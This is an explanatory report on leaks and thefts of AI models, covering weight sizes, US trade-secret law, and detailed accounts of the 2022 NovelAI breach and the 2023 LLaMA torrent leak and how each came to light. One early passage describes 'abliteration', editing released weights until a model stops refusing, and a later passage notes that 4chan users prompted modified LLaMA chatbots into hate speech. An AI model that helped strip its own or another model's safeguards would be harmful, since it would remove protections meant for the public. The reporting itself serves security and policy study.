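# Leaks and insider thefts of AI models, and how each was discovered

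## What can be taken from an AI developer, and how a theft comes to light

An AI model leak or theft occurs when someone copies a developer's trained model, software or confidential technical documents, then keeps, uses or publishes the copy without permission. Since 2022, this has happened to companies ranging in size from a start-up to Google. Some of the people responsible broke in from outside, while others were insiders, meaning people to whom the developer had given access. Insiders included employees and contractors, as well as customers or researchers who had received a copy of a model on terms that forbade them to share it. A few cases have produced indictments and sworn testimony, but for others the public record is little more than a short statement from the company.

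### Weights, code and documents

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts billions of them until the model's output improves. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, studied how developers could protect weights from theft. It focused on weights because they are the product of nearly everything a developer has paid for: computing time, training data and improvements to the training method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

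A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training. RAND listed only two things the thief would still need. One is the computing power to run the model, which it put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). At that price, the sum reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The other is the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights.

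A developer also loses control over how its model is used once someone else has the weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor customers, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this when someone runs the model on private hardware. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that users alter the weights developers choose to publish until the models stop refusing requests, a process nicknamed "abliteration". A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 results. Someone with stolen weights could remove a model's safeguards in the same way.

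An AI developer's source code is the set of instructions its programmers write for preparing data, training models and running them. It does not include the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, so a thief who takes only the code would still need data and computing power to train a working model. The code reveals how the developer does this work, though, which can save a competitor a good deal of trial and error. Someone who already has the weights can immediately use the code for running the model.

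Technical documents are a step further from a working product, because they can't be run on a computer. They may describe the design of a chip, the way a data centre links thousands of chips together, or a training method that the developer has never published. They help the reader avoid failed attempts, and are most useful to an organisation that already has engineers and money. A case from outside AI, the Ninth Circuit's *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), suggests how much time they can save. It concerns the theft of thousands of confidential documents and files from Comet, a maker of x-ray and radio-frequency equipment. By the court's account, the people who had them delivered complete designs and a development plan for a competitor's new product lines in nine days.

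### How much there is to carry

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) times the number of bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes.

- 7 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 14 billion bytes, or 14 GB
- 65 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 130 GB

The smaller model fits on a cheap memory stick and the larger on a pocket-sized portable drive. At an upload speed of 100 megabits per second, the 14 GB would take about 19 minutes to send and the 130 GB just under three hours. A thief can shrink the files by making a quantised copy, which uses fewer bits for each parameter and is slightly less accurate. At four bits per parameter, the two models take up 3.5 GB and 32.5 GB.

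The largest models are harder to move. RAND wrote in 2024 that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, were reaching terabytes. One terabyte holds 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, and sending it over the same connection would take about 22 hours. RAND noted that a transfer of that size is easier for a defender to notice or block. It added that most work with a model does not require a person to read the full set of weights, so a developer can give staff an interface that lets them use the model but not copy it.

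Neither point helps much with documents. The description of an architecture is tiny by comparison, and many more people need to know it, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model run efficiently. As RAND observed, it can leave the building "in the mind of an engineer". A developer could reasonably treat a 130 GB transfer to an unknown address as a warning sign, but employees routinely open design documents, and a theft may differ only in the number of documents or where the copies go.

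### How a developer finds out

A thief who copies files leaves the originals in place, so the developer's products keep working and nothing appears to be missing. The developer may be able to detect the copying from records of who opened which files or how much data left the network, but only if it keeps such records and someone examines them. Otherwise, the first sign of the theft comes from outside the company.

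Losses therefore come to light by different routes, and the route depends on which signal came first.

*Found by the victim* covers cases in which the developer discovered the loss through its own logs, staff or searches before the material appeared anywhere else. For example, a security team might notice an unusual series of uploads and confront the employee while the files are still in a private account.

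*Exposed by publication* covers cases in which somebody posted the material publicly and the loss became known as a result. A case belongs in this category whether a stranger or an employee of the developer first recognised the files, because by then anyone could download them.

*Exposed by use* covers cases in which someone was seen exploiting the material, for instance to found or promote a company. A case still belongs here if the developer's logs later confirm the theft, as when a former colleague's sales pitch leads the security team to check old download records.

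These routes expose some thieves more often than others. Publication is hard to overlook, at least once the material has attracted attention. Use is visible only when the user has something to show to investors or customers, and a person who runs stolen weights on a private server may never be noticed. A developer may also find a theft and deal with it quietly. The known cases therefore overrepresent thieves who published or boasted, and nobody can calculate from them how many thefts have gone unnoticed.

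### Three dates that reports merge

Every case has a date when someone took the material, a date when the developer found out, and a date when the public did. News reports often give only one of these, usually the last, and present it as the date of the theft.

In an invented example, an engineer copies files from May to the following April. The employer's security staff discover the copying that December, 19 months after it began, and the company informs the police. Prosecutors obtain an indictment, which stays under seal until the engineer is arrested in March. The public learns of the theft only then, three months after the company did, when a newspaper reports that an engineer "has stolen" AI secrets. A reader of that report could easily suppose that the theft was recent and that the company had caught it quickly.

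The time between a theft and its discovery shows how well the developer was watching, and how long the thief could work undisturbed. How much later the public learns of the theft depends on decisions by the company, the police and the courts. When someone posts weights on a public forum, the developer and the public may learn of the loss within hours of each other, which leaves only the time between the theft and the posting to establish. That is often the hardest interval to establish, because an anonymous poster has no reason to explain when or how the copy was made.

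### What the law calls these acts

Most of the court cases arise under American law, where the central term is the trade secret. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, requires information to meet several conditions. The information must actually be secret, so that others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret. The definition covers designs, methods, programs and codes, however they are stored, so weights, source code and design documents can all qualify.

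Facts that an employee has memorised can also qualify as trade secrets, but skills and abilities developed on the job do not. AI engineers change employers often, and many disputes are about which of the two an engineer took to a new job. The parties may also dispute whether the developer took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. If it gave its weights to many outside researchers, even under contract, a defendant can argue that it did not.

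Federal law has two separate crimes for taking trade secrets. For the one called theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must prove under the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)* that the defendant knowingly took or copied the information, meant to turn it to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Downloading, uploading and photographing all count, even if the owner still has the original. The economic benefit requirement fits an employee who founds a competitor better than it fits someone who posts weights for anyone to download. The maximum penalty for an individual is ten years in prison and a fine of $250,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*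 (2014).

Economic espionage covers the same acts of taking and copying but requires a different state of mind. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, the defendant must have intended or known that the acts would benefit a foreign government, its agent, or an organisation it substantially owns or controls. Benefit to a private company abroad is not enough. This distinction affected the outcome for Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), a jury found him guilty on seven counts of each crime, but the judge later threw out the espionage counts and let the theft counts stand. Each espionage count had carried up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

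It is not entirely clear whether the foreign government must also have been involved in the theft. The model instruction's commentary recommends using the instruction when there is evidence of intelligence activity sponsored or coordinated by a foreign government. But Courthouse News quoted an earlier order by the judge in Ding's case holding that the statute does not require such involvement.

Prosecutors can also bring charges that do not depend on a trade secret. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* notes that defendants in trade secret cases can often be indicted for computer fraud or wire fraud as well.

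In a prosecution, the government accuses a person of a crime and must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. An indictment is only the accusation, which a grand jury approves before the defence has presented its side. A guilty verdict is a trial jury's finding, but the judge can set it aside if no rational jury could have reached it on the evidence, and an appeal court can also overturn it.

In a civil suit, the company itself brings the claim, and nobody goes to prison as a result. The company asks for money, an injunction (a court order forbidding the defendant to use the material) and sometimes its lawyers' fees. It generally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. The complaint that opens the suit gives only the company's version of events. Awards can also be overturned on appeal. Comet won damages, an injunction and fees against its competitor, XP Power, but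 lost all of them on appeal in July 2026 (*A $40 Million Jury Instruction Error Sends Trade Secret Dispute Back*, National Law Review, 2026). The trial judge had misinstructed the jury on which side had to prove whether others could readily have worked out the secrets, so the appeals court ordered a new trial.

A takedown notice is a much milder measure, and it rests on copyright instead of trade-secret law. The owner of a work writes to a website that hosts a copy, identifies the work and the copy, and states in good faith that the copy is unauthorised. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* says that such a notice is not a lawsuit and that the website is free to ignore it. Most websites comply promptly because doing so protects them from damages for what their users have posted. The person who posted the file can send a counter-notice, and the website must then restore the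 file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court.

A single takedown notice can cover many code repositories on one site. After Meta's LLaMA weights leaked, the company sent a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories. Notices are far less effective against torrents, because people who download a file by torrent also upload pieces of it to one another, so no single host can withdraw it. A takedown notice is also useful to anyone reconstructing a leak, because the developer has to claim the material as its own and must have learned of the loss by the date of the notice.

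## The NovelAI image model, October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service run by Anlatan, a company based in Delaware. It opened in June 2021 as a tool for writing stories with a language model, and on 3 October 2022 it added an image generator that specialised in anime. Three days later the company suffered a breach. Its source code and trained models were soon circulating on public forums, and anyone with a suitable graphics card could run the new generator without subscribing.

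### Why a paid anime model was worth copying

Anlatan built its image model on Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI and its academic partners had released for free that August. Stable Diffusion has three parts. A text encoder called CLIP converts the user's prompt into numbers. A network called the U-Net uses those numbers to turn random noise into a compressed picture over a series of steps. A component called the VAE then expands the result into a full image.

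At a public question session around 10 October, Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, discussed the cost of training Stable Diffusion. According to the lightly edited transcript in imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, it took 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips at about $4 an hour, which comes to roughly $600,000. Anlatan could use the resulting model for free, as could any competitor. Its own contribution was to train the model further on a collection of pictures based on Danbooru, a site where users label anime images in detail, and to make some changes to the method.

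NovelAI described one of these changes in *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*, a post from the same month. CLIP processes a prompt in successive layers, and NovelAI trained its model on the output of the second-to-last layer instead of the final one. Its engineers had compared the final layer's output with that of an earlier layer, using test prompts such as "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress". Miku is a virtual singer with turquoise hair, and red from the dress tended to spread to her hair and eyes, especially with the final layer.

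Demand was heavy from the start, and Nieman Lab reported that the company had to pause the service for emergency maintenance because its infrastructure could not handle the load. By 13 October, users of the Japanese illustration site Pixiv had posted 2,111 works tagged with NovelAI's name. Many Japanese artists were angry about the model, and Virginia Hilton, NovelAI's community manager, thought this had to do with how accurately it imitated anime styles.

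The model was also easy to copy and run. Mostaque described Stable Diffusion as a two-gigabyte file, which takes less than three minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. NovelAI's version had the same architecture, so free software written for Stable Diffusion could run it with little adjustment.

### What the intruder took, and from where

Whoever packaged the stolen files as a torrent included a readme, which Genius-Society's *NovelAI Mirror*, a later repost, reproduces. The packager listed "NovelAI's trained models and source for Stable Diffusion" and "some other things", and urged downloaders to keep sharing the files so that they would stay available. NovelAI acknowledged that some of its software and source code had leaked, according to *新闻* ("News"), a page on novelai.dev, a Chinese-language community guide with no evident connection to the company.

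A takedown notice that Anlatan (2022) later sent to GitHub is better evidence that the leaked code was genuine. Anlatan identified one of the leaked components as "hydra", the backend software that runs on its servers. It stated under penalty of perjury that the notice was accurate, and wrote that the user who had reposted hydra was not authorised to access the repository holding the original. The leak therefore included company code from at least one restricted repository.

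*NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a community guide to a later model, says data from the leak indicated that Anlatan had filtered the tags naming individual artists out of its training data.

It is much less clear how the intruder got in. Analytics India Magazine reported that a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, extracted the model "using an exploit on GitHub", which could mean a stolen password as easily as a flaw in GitHub's software. The phrase also doesn't establish where the weights were stored. GitHub blocks ordinary files larger than 100 MB, so a model of several gigabytes may well have been stored elsewhere, in a place the intruder could reach using information found in the code. It is also uncertain whether the person who posted the files on 4chan was the person who broke in.

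### Whether the company knew first

The public record does not show how Anlatan discovered the intrusion. Its staff could have spotted unusual access in their logs before the files appeared, or they could have heard about the leak from someone who had seen it on 4chan. The breach is dated 6 October, and Mostaque was publicly discussing the theft by about 10 October.

Mostaque said that NovelAI had just published a list of its improvements to Stable Diffusion and, before the theft, had been planning to open-source them very soon, he believed the following week. If he was right, the thief obtained some technical methods only slightly before their planned release. He did not say that NovelAI had planned to release the weights.

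No known account mentions an alert, a log entry or an employee's discovery before the posting. The case therefore belongs provisionally under *exposed by publication*, but it could move to *found by the victim* if Anlatan produced a dated log showing that it detected the theft earlier.

No charges are publicly known, and the intruder remains unidentified. The people named in the disputes that followed were accused of reusing or redistributing the material, not of breaking in.

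### The dispute over AUTOMATIC1111's code

The best-known of them was AUTOMATIC1111, a pseudonymous programmer who had written a free interface for Stable Diffusion. The interface let people with no programming experience run image models on their own computers, and it became a common way of using the stolen weights. According to Genius-Society, many of the installation packages circulating at the time combined it with NovelAI's model files.

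Soon after the leak, the AUTOMATIC1111 interface added support for hypernetworks, small additional networks that change the images a model produces without changing its main weights. According to novelai.dev, this allowed the interface to work with the leaked model. On 11 October, five days after the breach, the interface gained another setting, and users who entered the value 31337 got results at home that were close to those of NovelAI's official paid service.

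NovelAI's core developers believed that the hypernetwork code must be connected to their stolen source code, and administrators of the Stable Diffusion community asked AUTOMATIC1111 to remove it. He refused, saying that he had written the code himself, that hypernetworks were not unique to NovelAI, and that the disputed function derived from open-source work published on 21 December 2021, more than nine months before NovelAI's image generator opened. He also accused NovelAI of using his code.

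Mostaque sided with NovelAI, at least on conduct. He approved banning AUTOMATIC1111 from Stability AI's server on the chat platform Discord, and said he had relied partly on messages that were not public. He said Stability AI did not support stolen code or leaked models. The subject was sensitive for the company because its own weights had leaked after it released them to academics. He added that Stability AI had no commercial partnership with NovelAI and had not tried to have the interface removed from GitHub. On 13 October the project also disappeared from the pinned guide on Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum.

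The evidence for copying from the leak is weak. AUTOMATIC1111 added the feature when it was useful mainly to people with the leaked files, which suggests he wanted his interface to run them. But a programmer can make software compatible with a file by examining the file or working from published research, without copying the original developer's program. Analytics India Magazine concluded that his code was open source and earlier than NovelAI's. Even if one function came first, other code he added that week could still have been copied, and only a line-by-line comparison could settle the matter.

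The only copying anyone admitted was by NovelAI, from AUTOMATIC1111's interface. Mostaque said that NovelAI had acknowledged copying code covered by the AGPL, a licence that requires anyone offering modified software over a network to share its source. He said NovelAI removed the code when it was notified, and apologised. His account of the licensing is hard to follow, because he said in the same session that AUTOMATIC1111's interface was not open source. Users were still asking about its licence on 9 November.

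### Anlatan's takedown notices

By 19 October, novelai.dev was warning that links to various models were going dead and asking readers with spare capacity to provide backups. It did not say who had removed the models. The earliest dated notices attributed to Anlatan are two complaints the company is said to have sent to Google on 12 November.

The text of both complaints appears in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion on Hugging Face whose Japanese title alleges copyright infringement. A user there quoted the complaints and gave their numbers in Lumen, a public database of takedown requests, as 29484955 and 29484957. In each one, the sender wrote that people were using a notebook on Colab, Google's service for running code on rented machines, to distribute leaked NovelAI checkpoints, which are saved files of a model's weights. The sender also wrote that Google's form would not accept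 a Colab address, and the infringing links were recorded under Google Drive instead. The quotation comes from an anonymous user who was alleging infringement, so it is weaker evidence than the notices themselves would be.

Hugging Face received a complaint as well. The archive in Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* has an entry for NovelAI dated 22 November 2022.

The most informative notice is the one in GitHub's archive under 30 November. In it, Anlatan objected to a repository named "ImageAI-4chan-lowvram-ver", which had direct download links to the leaked software and contained a copy of hydra. "Lowvram" refers to graphics cards with little memory, so the repository was apparently meant to let the model run on cheaper computers. Anlatan wrote that this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and development code. It had no contact information for the user.

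Anlatan also listed 23 forks, which are copies that other GitHub users make of a repository. Sixteen had "NovelAI" in their names where the original had "ImageAI". A fork normally keeps the name the original had when it was copied, so the owner had probably renamed the repository to make it less conspicuous. GitHub contacted some or all of the owners and gave them a chance to make changes before disabling anything.

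These notices targeted a ready-made notebook, a popular hosting site and a repository with instructions, the places where newcomers were most likely to find the model. They could not stop people from sharing the original torrent. Even Hugging Face later hosted Genius-Society's repost of the files.

### Models said to descend from the leak

Stolen weights can also survive inside other models. A hobbyist can continue training them on new pictures, or merge them with another model of the same architecture. The simplest merge is a weighted average of each pair of corresponding numbers:

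M = aN + (1 − a)O

N stands for NovelAI's weights, O for the other model's, and *a* for NovelAI's share of the merge. If a weight is 0.60 in NovelAI's model and 0.46 in the other, an equal merge gives 0.53. The merged file matches neither original model, so a search for exact copies of the leaked checkpoint will miss it.

Users have made this accusation against several popular anime models, including Anything v3, Anything v4.0 and the OrangeMixs family. For Anything v3, the accuser in the Hugging Face discussion relied on the two complaints to Google, but the quoted text concerns notebooks that distributed NovelAI's own checkpoints and never mentions Anything v3. The accuser also claimed that the model's publisher had confessed, and linked to a discussion elsewhere. Other participants dismissed the posts as spam, and one said that Anlatan had sent no such notice about the model. Anything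 v3 may still derive from the leak, as many users assumed, but the complaints to Google are not evidence that it does.

The claim about OrangeMixs is more specific. An account called githubLEAKnovelai alleged that the OrangeMixs merge recipe, the list of models that went into the mixture, included "animefull-final-pruned", the name of a leaked NovelAI checkpoint. A recipe published by a model's own maker amounts to an admission and is far better evidence than a stranger's suspicion, provided the maker labelled the models correctly. Another account, crackedNovelailLEAKmodel, said that the same checkpoint had been mixed into Anything v4.0. The names suggest that both accounts were created to make these complaints.

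A model's behaviour can also be a clue that it descends from NovelAI's. Because NovelAI trained on the second-to-last layer of CLIP, its model works properly only when the user's software reads the prompt from that layer. A descendant would probably need the same setting, but so would an unrelated model whose maker had adopted the method from NovelAI's post.

Comparing the weights would be more convincing, provided the comparison allowed for common ancestry. Every model trained from Stable Diffusion resembles every other, so overall similarity to NovelAI's model means little. An investigator would first subtract Stable Diffusion's weights, S, from each model to isolate what later training had changed. For a simple merge, the remainders fit together as follows:

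M − S = a(N − S) + (1 − a)(O − S)

If NovelAI's changes to hundreds of millions of weights reappeared in another model, all scaled down by the same factor, coincidence would be a very unlikely explanation. A faint resemblance would be less conclusive, because two teams training separately on Danbooru images might shift some weights in similar directions. The accusers of Anything v3 presented no such comparison of the weights.

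### The official release of the old weights

Such a test no longer requires a stolen file, because NovelAI has since released the weights of "NovelAI Diffusion Anime V1 (Full)", which it calls its oldest anime model, for research and personal use. The release was out by 11 September 2024, when a user named TheFresh (2024) proposed minor corrections to its description in *Update README.md*. *NovelAI Diffusion V3* identifies the leaked model as V1, and the leaked file's name, "animefull", fits the official title.

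By then the company had already launched V3, in November 2023, built on a newer and larger version of Stable Diffusion. It has also released V1's sibling model, trained on a smaller and cleaner set of images. According to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, the sibling model is no longer on the service's selection list.

Both the original Stable Diffusion licence and a Creative Commons licence apply to the published weights. The Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to do so on the same terms. Hobbyists therefore now have permission to build on the official V1 file, but that permission does not cover a company that sells access to a merged model. The release does not include hydra. It contains only the U-Net and the VAE, and users have to take the remaining components from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

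## Meta's LLaMA weights, 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) and invited researchers to apply for the weights. Within about a week a 4chan user had posted them as a torrent. The torrent included a download link that Meta had apparently sent to an approved recipient, so whoever leaked the weights does not seem to have broken into anything.

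### A release for approved researchers

LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the release as a help to researchers who lacked the computing power to train or run large models, and so could not easily study why such models produce biased, toxic or false text. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most tasks.

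Meta considered applications for access case by case. It invited academics, industry research laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society organisations to apply, and its licence prohibited commercial use. Meta later stated in a notice to GitHub that nobody could reproduce or distribute LLaMA without its express written permission.

Meta's *LLaMA*, the instructions published with the public code for running the models, explains how people got the weights. An applicant filled in a Google form. If Meta approved the request, it emailed the applicant a signed URL to paste into a short script, which then downloaded the files. A signed URL is a web address containing a code that the server checks before sending a file. The link normally works for anyone who has it, unless the server also requires a login.

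Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers send prompts, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Researchers could not then have examined the weights or retrained the models. A restricted release allows both, but the developer has to rely on choosing recipients well and on their fear of the consequences of breaking the licence. Once a researcher had downloaded LLaMA, no technical barrier stopped them from copying it.

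According to 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked*, industry researchers and well-known AI enthusiasts complained that Meta had refused them access to LLaMA for no apparent reason.

### The torrent on 4chan

Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that a user called "llamanon" posted the leak at around 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday (2 March), in a thread on 4chan's technology board where users tried out chatbots for role-playing. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the torrent to 3 March, a Friday, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also gives Friday.

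Time zones do not explain the difference, because it was still Thursday morning in New York when llamanon reportedly posted. The American reporters may have dated the leak from the day it spread beyond 4chan, or seen a later torrent. The first post was more likely on 2 March, because Analytics India Magazine is more specific about the time and the thread.

Accounts also disagree about the contents. Analytics India Magazine reported that llamanon released the 7-billion and 65-billion models, but by that weekend a torrent with all four was in circulation. In *LLaMA INT8 Inference guide*, llamanon linked to it and asked readers to download and share all the weights. A torrent link contains a fingerprint calculated from the files, so nobody could have added two models to an existing torrent without changing its link. Either llamanon first posted a smaller torrent and later switched to a complete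 one, or the first torrent was already complete and the magazine mentioned only the smallest and largest models. The guide doesn't settle which, because llamanon published it on 4 March and edited it the next day.

Somebody also submitted the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub through a pull request, a proposed change that any user can make and that others can read while the owner decides whether to accept it. The pull request, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", placed the link alongside Meta's application form, apparently as a joke about the approval process. A second pull request offered a different set of weights. 80 Level attributed the first pull request to the leaker and credited Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, with noticing the leak first.

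The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and that they matched.

### Downloads from Meta's own servers

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who uses the name shawwn online, published the transcript of an interview he gave The Verge on 6 March. While downloading the torrent, which he expected to take more than 16 hours, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link for Meta's servers. The leaker had evidently left their own signed URL in Meta's download script and shared the script along with the weights.

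Presser used the link to download all four models directly from Meta, at up to 220 megabytes per second. The download totaled 235 GB and took 19 minutes. He then opened the files in a torrent program, which began sharing them immediately. Torrent programs check files against the torrent's fingerprint before sharing them, so the copies from Meta and 4chan had to be identical.

Presser put the link into his own script and announced the script on Twitter. The link stopped working about two hours later. In an early version of *llama-dl*, his page for the script, he logged the closure at 2:43 a.m. Central time, apparently on Sunday 5 March. He told The Verge that he left a party to deal with it. By 3:58 a.m. he had uploaded the models to R2, a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare, and changed the script to download them from there. R2 did not charge for downloads, while most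 storage providers charge for each gigabyte downloaded, which would have cost him thousands of dollars if the models proved popular.

The link's closure is the earliest sign that Meta was responding to the leak. If the link was in llamanon's first torrent, it had kept working for more than two days after the post, while a pull request on Meta's GitHub page advertised the files. Presser assumed that someone at Meta had shut it off after seeing his announcement. It may also have expired automatically, since signed URLs often expire after a set time and it was nearly 1 a.m. in California. Meta's servers may well have recorded strangers using one researcher's link over the previous days, but nothing suggests anyone at Meta noticed.

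There is no known account of Meta detecting the leak before the files appeared on 4chan, so the case belongs under *exposed by publication*. The leak can be dated to within a week, which is unusually precise for an anonymous leak. The leaker cannot have received the link before applications opened on 24 February, and the files were public by 2 or 3 March.

### Meta's statement and takedown requests

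Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak when reporters asked about it. It told Vice (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. "Some" could refer to the leaker or to the people downloading the torrent. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about whether the files were authentic or where they had come from.

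By 7 March, Meta had asked Hugging Face to remove at least one copy of the weights. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero, a Hugging Face staff member, passed on such a request and asked the uploader and Meta to discuss it in public. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, warned users not to upload the weights.

OpSec Online sent GitHub the notice on Meta's behalf on 20 March, more than two weeks after Presser's script appeared. The notice named only Presser's repository, but OpSec wrote that it had looked at a representative number of the copies other users had made and believed that most or all of them infringed as well, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403. The notice relied on Meta's claim to own the copyright in LLaMA. It is doubtful whether copyright protects weights at all, since a computer calculates them and no human author chooses the numbers, but GitHub did not need to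 decide this before acting.

Removing the repositories did not delete any copies of the weights. Presser's repository contained a page of instructions and a script of a few lines, while the models were on Cloudflare's servers. As with NovelAI's leak, a takedown notice could not remove the torrent. People were also converting the files into new formats. TheBloke's *LLaMA 65B*, a conversion of the largest model posted on Hugging Face, uses a format introduced on 21 August 2023 and was still there in July 2026. Some of these conversions may come from legitimate downloads, but nobody could tell which by looking at the weights.

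### Whether the files identified the leaker

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had made the mistake of including a "unique identifier code" that Meta had created to catch leakers. This was probably the signed URL, which Presser also described as unique to the recipient. The URL was in the download script, so llamanon could have removed it by deleting one small file.

There is no good evidence that Meta had also hidden a mark in the weights, as Mistral did with the model that leaked in 2024 under the name "miqu". Di Ferrante's comparison suggests it had not, because if each recipient had received weights with a different mark, the leaked copy should not have matched another recipient's. Presser's download isn't evidence either way, because he used the leaker's own link and would have received the same mark as the leaker.

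Presser thought Meta could find the leaker by looking through its list of links for the one in the torrent. He was guessing at how the approval system worked, but this fits Meta's instructions, under which each approved applicant would receive a signed URL by email. He also doubted a rumour that the leaker was a Meta employee. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, likewise described the leaker in its newsletter as an unknown person Meta had given access to.

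A match would have given Meta the name on an application, but not necessarily the leaker's name. The applicant could have lied on the form, forwarded the email to a colleague or stored the script on a shared computer. Meta might have used its download records to narrow down who leaked the weights, particularly records of any use of the link before the torrent appeared. Meta is not known to have named anyone, and no lawsuit or prosecution over the leak is publicly known.

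Without the link, the search would have been much harder. A recipient who intends to leak a model downloads it the same way as an honest one, so the developer's logs show nothing unusual. The leaker then copies it on computers the developer cannot see. The suspects also include anyone who can use an approved applicant's copy. If a developer approved 1,000 researchers and each kept the model on a server that four colleagues could also use, any of 5,000 people could have posted it. Meta did not publish the number of approvals, and the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) later asked for it.

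The Center for AI Safety suggested borrowing a technique from film studios, which mark the advance copies they send to critics. A developer could give each recipient a slightly different version of the weights, for example by training in a hidden response to a secret prompt. If the model leaked, the developer could identify the source by trying the secret prompts until one worked. This might deter a careless leaker, but it would not recover a leaked model. Two recipients could also compare their copies and see that the weights differed, and further training might remove the mark.

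### LLaMA on ordinary computers

The leak mattered more because people did not need a data centre to use the files. Meta's instructions split the 65-billion-parameter model across eight graphics processors, and only the smallest model ran on one. Within days, hobbyists had reduced these requirements by quantising the weights.

| Model | Leaked files | Graphics processors in Meta's instructions | Weights at 4 bits each |
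|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 13.5 GB | 1 | 3.4 GB |
| 13B | 26.0 GB | 2 | 6.5 GB |
| 33B | 65.1 GB | 4 | 16.3 GB |
| 65B | 130.6 GB | 8 | 32.6 GB |

The last column is a quarter of the file size, because the original weights use 16 bits each. Running a model takes some additional memory.

By 4 March llamanon had published instructions for running the models at 8 bits. The largest model takes up about 65 GB at that precision, and a user reported running it on a single A100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, rented for $1.50 an hour. Analytics India Magazine reported that other people had run a LLaMA model on an RTX 3060, a graphics card for home gaming, and the smallest model on an ordinary processor at several words a second. On 9 March *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) added instructions for cards with as little as 6 GB of memory.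 According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter model on a MacBook.

Early users often got poor text from the models and concluded that Meta had exaggerated. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which he thought made word choice too random and did nothing to discourage repetition. After changing them, he thought the largest model came close to GPT-3, an informal impression based mainly on a few hours of asking it about Star Trek.

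Some people using LLaMA at home got it from Meta rather than from the leak. When Justine (2023) described improvements to llama.cpp, a free program that runs the models on ordinary computers, she told new users to request access from Meta. The leak let people avoid waiting for approval or risking refusal, and it gave the same tools to people Meta would never have approved.

### Fears of misuse and the case for openness

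The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a Meta competitor, was more worried about abilities nobody had discovered yet. He wrote that the more widely developers distribute models, the more likely someone is to discover a dangerous ability in one that nobody can withdraw.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, thought the leak had produced the worst combination, because most of the public still could not easily use LLaMA but it was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". *Runaway LLaMA* points out that Stanford University was withholding the weights of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA it had trained to follow instructions, while it consulted Meta, but people who did not intend to respect the licence did not have to wait.

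The best-documented misuse was on 4chan itself. In *'RedPilled AI'*, Siegel (2023) found that within two weeks of the leak, users were sharing guides to LLaMA and posting antisemitic conversations with modified versions of it. Others made chatbots that caricatured Black people and left-wing activists. It is hard to say how much of this depended on the leak. Siegel worked largely from screenshots and did not know how the users had altered the models, and some of the chatbots he described ran on Character.AI, a commercial service. The creator of BasedGPT, a LLaMA chatbot that users prompted into hate speech, said he had downloaded the model legitimately.

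Supporters of openness argued that outsiders had to be able to test models to find their faults and build safeguards. Di Ferrante also feared a monopoly if only OpenAI and a few similar companies could offer advanced models. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers sceptical of the warnings, observed that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time but that there seemed to be no documented cases. Presser recalled the similar alarm over OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which in his view had done no widespread harm.

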